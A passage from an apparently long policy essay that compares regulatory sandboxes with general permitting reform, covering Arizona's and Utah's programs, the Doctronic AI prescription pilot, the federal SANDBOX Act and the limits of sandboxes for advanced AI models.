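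The Permit Freedom Act, which grew out of Sandefur's 2017 paper, is the closest of these to the problem that sandboxes address. The version in the handbook covers permits from cities and counties. It includes the clear criteria and fair hearings that Sandefur proposed, and adds automatic approval if the city misses its deadline. Arizona enacted the law in 2023.

The handbook credits the law with large effects, citing a 2025 report by the Common Sense Institute, a research organisation. Average permitting time across Arizona fell 37 per cent, from 200 days to 126. Delays fell by more than 12 per cent in Phoenix, 49 per cent in Chandler and 64 per cent in Mesa. The report also projects 3,800 more homes a year by 2035 and house prices 5 per cent lower.

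Waiting times fell, as one would expect from a law that imposes deadlines. But the figures only compare waits before and after the law, and the Goldwater Institute is using them to promote its own bill. Fewer applications or more staff could also have shortened the wait, and the wide gap between Phoenix and Mesa suggests that local conditions mattered. A comparison with similar cities in other states would be better evidence. The figures for homes and prices are forecasts, so they cannot yet count as results.

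### Privilege for firms inside the sandbox

A clear attraction of general laws like these is that no official chooses who benefits. Knight and Mitchell worry about that choice in sandboxes. Participants get an early start over their competitors, and investors may take admission as a sign that regulators approve of the firm. Regulators' staff may answer a participant's legal questions when a competitor would have to pay a lawyer, and may come to regard firms that stay outside as less trustworthy. Participants also have a reason to lobby against admitting anyone else, just as licence holders do.

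Homie Title's admission in Utah caused a dispute of this kind. The state required title companies to get at least 30 per cent of their title business from unaffiliated sources, and the sandbox exempted Homie. The Salt Lake Tribune (2022) reported that its competitors, still subject to the rule, were upset and that state regulators had sent the office a four-page letter of concern. The newspaper's columnist asked for the records and learned that the office would release nothing until it had approved an application and finalised the agreement. Two critics quoted in another Tribune column complained that the program was supposed to be a sandbox, "not a 'Black Box'". Utah added public reporting requirements later that year.

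Homie estimated that it had saved customers about $12 million over 1,202 closings by September 2022, or roughly $10,000 per closing. An amount that large suggests that the estimate includes lower estate agents' commissions as well as cheaper title services. Even if the figure is right, it is a poor argument for exempting only one company, because if the 30 per cent rule was raising prices for no good reason, every title company should have been exempt.

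Knight and Mitchell propose several ways of limiting the privilege. Arizona follows few of them, and ALEC's model act does somewhat better.

| Proposed remedy | Arizona's program | ALEC's model act |
|---|---|---|
| Define innovation broadly | Excludes products with a widespread equivalent | Includes existing ideas |
| Allow appeals, or at least explain refusals | No appeal | Written reasons, but no appeal |
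| Keep tests no longer than necessary | 24 months, plus up to a year | 24 months, plus up to five years |
| Publish what regulators learn | Exempts program records from public inspection | Publishes waivers and agencies' recommendations |

The model act also directs the committee to count it in an applicant's favour if a competitor has already been in the sandbox. Knight and Mitchell support this, and they suggest letting trade associations apply on behalf of their members. They also give the option of dropping case-by-case approval and admitting any firm that meets published conditions, as Australia first did. That would remove most of the official's discretion, though established firms could lobby for conditions that suit them.

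Advocates of universal sandboxes have a partial reply. Reason's *Utah Eases Up on the Bureaucracy with Nation's First General Regulatory Sandbox* accepts that administrators might favour their friends, but argues that a single-industry sandbox is worse because it shuts out every firm in other industries. Libertas Institute's *Regulatory Sandboxes* also says states should not favour a few industries, although it advises them to begin with one so officials can get used to the idea. This answers a food manufacturer's complaint about being shut out of a fintech sandbox, but not the complaint of a title company competing with Homie, and a firm's closest competitors are usually in its own industry.

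General reform avoids most of this problem. Under the Permit Freedom Act, a city has to meet its deadline for every builder, and a builder gains nothing by knowing the official in charge. General laws can still treat people unequally. For example, recognising out-of-state licences could let a newcomer who trained under easier rules work beside an Arizonan who had to meet harder ones. But people can read the conditions in advance and don't have to ask for special treatment.

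Faster permits would not have helped Homie or TowPro, because the law prohibited what they wanted to do. The Right to Earn a Living Act might cover some of these prohibitions, but an agency or a judge would have to decide whether a rule was necessary without having seen what happens when a firm operates without it. A sandbox can provide that evidence, and Knight and Mitchell count fast learning among its main advantages over general reform.

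The two approaches work best in sequence, with a short test for one firm followed by a change in the law for every firm. TowPro's case came close to this, but that is not the usual outcome. In fiscal 2024, Utah's office did not recommend a permanent change to any law.

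## Sandboxes as an alternative to precautionary rules for AI, 2024 to 2026

State legislators introduced about 130 AI bills in 2023 and more than 1,000 in 2025, according to ALEC's *State AI Policy Toolkit* (2026), though fewer than 15 per cent of the 2025 bills became law. ALEC thinks states should study and test AI before they regulate it, and offers a model bill for an AI sandbox based on Utah's.

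### Testing first or proving safety first

Supporters of an AI sandbox argue that these bills regulate the technology early, when legislators have little evidence of harm and have to guess which uses will be dangerous and which safeguards will work. In a sandbox, a few firms do business under supervision while the state watches what goes wrong. Legislators can then write rules for the harms that appeared and repeal old rules that turned out to protect nobody.

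Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, argues for sandboxes in *The Case for Private AI Governance*, published in The Regulatory Review. Companies would begin selling before a full set of rules existed, and would share more information with the government in exchange for lighter consequences for certain harms. Frazier also suggests that a state could tell participants to test different privacy notices and user controls. That would be closer to a real experiment than anything in Arizona's program.

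A bill introduced in Hawaii in 2024, by contrast, proposed to write the precautionary principle into state law and create an office to decide when companies could offer new AI tools to consumers. Developers would have to provide "affirmative proof of safety", and the state would regulate any substantial possible risk, "even if the supporting evidence is speculative". The same clause calls for a balance between innovation and residents' well-being, so Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* exaggerates when it objects that such a principle amounts to never doing anything for the first time. But a developer who must prove safety before any customer uses the product can offer only laboratory evidence, and a sandbox would add evidence from real use.

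Some opponents of the Hawaii bill don't ask for a sandbox. Thierer, now a fellow at the R Street Institute, wants regulators to act on actual evidence of harm, and Reason adds that product liability and other existing laws already allow for this. On that view, a sandbox is useful only where a rule blocks a use of AI.

### The Goldwater Institute on AI

The Goldwater Institute published a report on data centres in January 2026 and a paper on the benefits of AI in August. Both argue that public debate exaggerates the technology's downsides, and neither proposes a sandbox.

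Springman and Beard (2026), in *Data Centers*, accuse Arizona cities of a "bubble wrap mentality", in which officials add restrictions until productive activity becomes impossible. Their main argument concerns property rights. Proposition 207, which Arizona voters approved in 2006, requires the government to compensate owners when a regulation reduces their property's value. Springman and Beard think that Phoenix and Tucson have exposed themselves to lawsuits by restricting where data centres can go. They want the state to streamline zoning and permits, set clear rules and otherwise leave the market alone.

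Mesa exempted sites already under consideration but requires waivers for future data centres, which Springman and Beard call an unnecessary layer of bureaucracy. The same criticism could also be made of sandboxes, because they make each business wait for an official's approval. The report is weaker on electricity prices. They point out that Virginia has below-average prices and one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres, but this doesn't show what Virginians would be paying without the data centres.

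The August paper is by Domenico Ferraro, an associate professor at Arizona State University. In *Harnessing the Value of AI at Home and in the Workplace*, Ferraro (2026) argues that economic statistics miss much of AI's value because households use it for unpaid work such as cooking, repairs and planning. The paper's best figures come from professional work. In one experiment, ChatGPT cut the time professionals needed for writing tasks by 40 per cent and raised the quality of their work by 18 per cent. Ferraro accepts that this does not prove an equal gain at home. Ferraro also warns of unsafe advice and exposure of private data, and recommends privacy protections and checks on high-stakes claims.

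In the summary of its 2026 paper *What AI Is Already Doing for Ordinary Americans*, the Goldwater Institute writes that "Businesses need room to experiment". A sandbox could give them that room, but so could having no permit requirement, which fits better with the institute's other proposals.

### Utah's AI program

Utah has the most practical experience with the idea. Its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, enacted in March 2024, created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in the state's Department of Commerce. This program is separate from the universal sandbox that admitted TowPro.

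A company can ask the Utah office for a "regulatory mitigation agreement", which is a temporary waiver with conditions. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it cannot grant one alone because the agency that regulates the industry must take part. The agreement need not lift a rule entirely. It can instead cover compensation for users, the time a firm has to correct a violation, and fines, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. The office also makes rules on what participants must tell consumers and report to the state, and it reports the results to a legislative committee each November.

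The first agreement, signed with ElizaChat in December 2024, gave fairly narrow relief. The company makes a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers, and its conversations might stray into therapy, which requires a licence. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat* reports that the company got 30 days to correct any such lapse. In return, it had to refer severe cases to trusted adults and meet data privacy standards. It also shares data with the state, according to Government Technology. A second company, Dentacor, signed an agreement in 2025 for a tool that helps diagnose certain dental conditions.

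The agreement with Doctronic went much further. Utah normally requires a doctor to issue a prescription, but Doctronic's AI may renew existing prescriptions for 192 low-risk drugs. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Learning from Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox* (2026) says that the state agreed not to enforce its professional licensing rules against the company for one year. The state waived nothing else, so health privacy and cybersecurity laws still apply, and patients still need a doctor for a new prescription. The drug list limits how much damage one mistake can do, but does not by itself limit how many patients a mistake could affect.

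Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed this agreement with Doctronic in October 2025 and announced it the following January, according to Open Minds' *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office Of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. The state's Division of Professional Licensing was also a party. By July 2026, however, Constantin reported in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (2026) that the board wanted the pilot halted. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) adds that federal law technically does not allow AI to handle prescriptions either. Utah could waive only its own requirements, so the pilot depended on the FDA, which had signalled it would not intervene.

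Utah expanded the program anyway. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported in October that the new pilots included acne care and postpartum physical therapy. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) listed Legion, Nolla and August AI alongside Doctronic, and reported that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on. The outside evaluators are an improvement, because a firm that depends on a waiver has a reason to report that its test is going well.

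Utah's clearest lesson so far came from a study that the office conducted alongside its agreements. After consulting hundreds of people about AI and mental health, the office recommended legal protection for developers who follow best practices, guidance for therapists who use AI, and limits on data sales and targeted advertising. Cox and Busse (2025), in *Utah Has Found the Right Middle Ground on Artificial Intelligence*, report that these recommendations became HB 452, which the legislature passed unanimously. Spencer Cox is Utah's governor and Margaret Busse runs the Department of Commerce, so they have an interest in praising the program, but even they credit the consultation for the law. ElizaChat had been under agreement for only six months when they wrote in June 2025. A state can evidently base a rule on evidence without waiving existing rules, although talking to ElizaChat may have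 helped the office.

Utah has not used its sandbox as a reason to avoid general rules either. *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* (Banta, 2026) describes the tests as a way to find out where the state might need more regulation. Four days before publishing that article, The Salt Lake Tribune reported that Cox was calling for mandatory safety reports and whistleblower protection.

The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the program, admits that agreements with one company at a time involve a lot of paperwork and risk favouritism. It proposes that states move to waivers for any system that meets a performance benchmark, so that competitors could qualify by passing the same test. Officials would find the benchmark hard to define in advance, but data from the first pilots would help.

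### The SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced a federal version in September 2025. Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* presents the bill, called the SANDBOX Act, as relief from "outdated or inflexible federal rules". The program would belong to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The bill's text, in AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), sets out the procedure:

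1. The applicant lists the rules it wants waived and explains why the benefits outweigh the risks. OSTP has 14 days to send the application to the agencies in charge of those rules.
2. Each agency has 90 days to decide, and may ask for 30 more. If it misses the deadline, OSTP presumes that it does not object.
3. An agency that refuses must explain what harm the waiver could cause, how likely that harm is, and why changes to the application would not solve the problem.
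4. The applicant may appeal to OSTP's director, who can overrule the agency.
5. Before a waiver takes effect, the applicant signs an agreement on how it will limit the risks.

Agencies would weigh the benefits against the risks of harm to health and safety, economic damage, and unfair or deceptive trade practices. The possible benefits include new jobs and greater efficiency for the applicant's business, so a firm might qualify without offering consumers anything better. The bill defines economic damage as "tangible, physical harm" to a consumer's property or assets, and it is unclear whether wrongly refusing someone a loan would count. That could matter because the US Chamber of Commerce has asked the government to relax the rule that lenders must explain refusals, according to Kraus (2026) in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*.

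A waiver would last two years. OSTP would have to renew it on request, up to four times, unless circumstances had materially changed or the firm was breaking its agreement. A firm could operate under a waiver for up to ten years, though Nabil gives the maximum as twelve, which is the lifetime of the program. Participants would have to report harmful incidents within 72 hours and disclose publicly that their product was being tested. The bill sets no limit on the number of customers.

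Every year OSTP would also send Congress a list of rules to repeal or amend, which Congress could act on by simple majority, without a Senate filibuster. The James Madison Institute compares this process to clinical trials, with regulations in place of medicines. The comparison is too generous because clinical trials usually have a control group, whereas the bill relies heavily on reports from participants and does not require OSTP to compare those participants with firms that still follow the rule.

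The bill has not become law. Legisletter's *S. 2750* (2025) showed no action by May 2026 beyond the bill's referral to Cruz's own committee, and the bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects members of the next Congress to want heavier regulation. Their bills would still have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation.

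### Objections to AI sandboxes

*The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, a September 2026 report from the Center for American Progress, objects that the bill would create a mechanism for broad federal deregulation in the name of innovation. The bill's definitions support this objection, because they cover any product or business method that uses AI even in part, and almost any federal rule, including rules unrelated to AI. A factory that uses AI to schedule its machines could at least apply for relief from a workplace safety rule.

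Goodwin adds in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0* that the White House could hand out exemptions as political favours, with little transparency or oversight. The complaint about transparency is only partly fair, since OSTP would have to name every participant in an annual report to Congress and include the application materials. Kraus also points out that the program could not waive federal statutes, state laws or consumers' right to sue. Little would restrain OSTP within federal regulation, though, because its director could propose a waiver, appeal against an agency's refusal and then decide that appeal.

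Nabil, who works for the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, supports AI sandboxes but thinks this one is badly designed. The bill's stated purpose is growth and jobs, but Nabil thinks it should be learning that leads to better rules. OSTP also lacks the expertise of a regulator like the FDA, so Nabil would have such agencies run their own sandboxes, with public selection criteria and tests of one to two years. Supporters can reply that the annual list to Congress would turn lessons into law, but Nabil considers that route too slow and too political.

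The bill partly remedies regulatory privilege. If OSTP itself applies for and obtains a waiver, any company may ask to use it. This is fairer to competitors, but a waiver open to everyone for up to ten years looks more like the deregulation that the Center for American Progress fears than like a test.

Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, doubts that better design is enough. Allen's review of fintech sandboxes, *Regulatory Sandboxes: One Decade On* (2025), finds evidence that they benefit firms but hardly any that they benefit the public. For example, economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that Britain's sandbox helped young firms raise money, but cautioned that this did not settle whether sandboxes improve welfare overall.

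Allen also questions how much regulators learn from sandboxes. Firms that designed their products to comply with the law have no reason to apply, so regulators see a skewed sample. An agency that has chosen a firm may also become a "cheerleader" for it. Canadian regulators faced this problem when cryptocurrency platforms still could not comply with securities law at the end of their sandbox terms. The regulators made the exemptions permanent instead of shutting the platforms down.

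Allen proposes that regulators instead talk to firms and issue guidance, which requires no waiver. A 2019 report by a United Nations adviser and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that regulators could resolve most questions raised by sandbox tests without a live test. HB 452 supports Allen on this point, but Doctronic is a counterexample, because guidance alone could not have let software renew prescriptions while Utah enforced its licensing rules.

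The article's other argument, that generative AI has too few uses to deserve special treatment, is out of date. Allen's examples come from 2024 and early 2025 and include a model that miscounted the letters in "strawberry". By March 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation cited AI agents that build entire software projects and medical systems with perfect scores on the US licensing exam. As AI improves, the public loses more when useful systems are kept off the market, but a badly supervised system could also do more damage.

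### Harm that spreads beyond the test

Arizona's limits on customers and transactions capped the losses from a failed payments trial, because those losses would fall mainly on people who had signed up. Utah's prescription pilot is similar, because any harm falls on Doctronic's patients and the state can end the agreement.

A test of a powerful general-purpose model may have no such boundary. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone who has downloaded them can keep using and altering the model after the test ends, and no exit plan can recover those copies. A model that can help someone attack computer networks also endangers people who never used it, so a cap on users does not limit how many people could be harmed. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can restrict or withdraw access, but a single malicious user might still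 do great damage before anyone noticed.

Small tests are also unlikely to detect rare disasters. If a model caused a catastrophe once in every million uses, a test with 10,000 uses would have about a 1 per cent chance of revealing the problem. After release, a popular model might reach a million uses within a day.

For many general-purpose models, a sandbox would also have few rules to waive. Doctronic needed relief from a licensing rule, but Congress has not required a licence to release a model. Sandboxes are therefore a natural alternative to existing rules that obstruct AI in medicine, lending or transport, but are less useful in the dispute over whether to create new rules for the most capable models.

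Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create such a rule by requiring developers to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). This permit requirement carries the risks of delay and lobbying that Sandefur describes in *Permit Freedom*, though releasing a dangerous model could fall under Sandefur's exception for serious, irreversible accidents. Sandefur wants permits to depend on a clear and objective test, which is much harder to design for a general-purpose model than for a driver. The regulator would have to decide how much evidence of safety is enough without any record of how the public uses the model.
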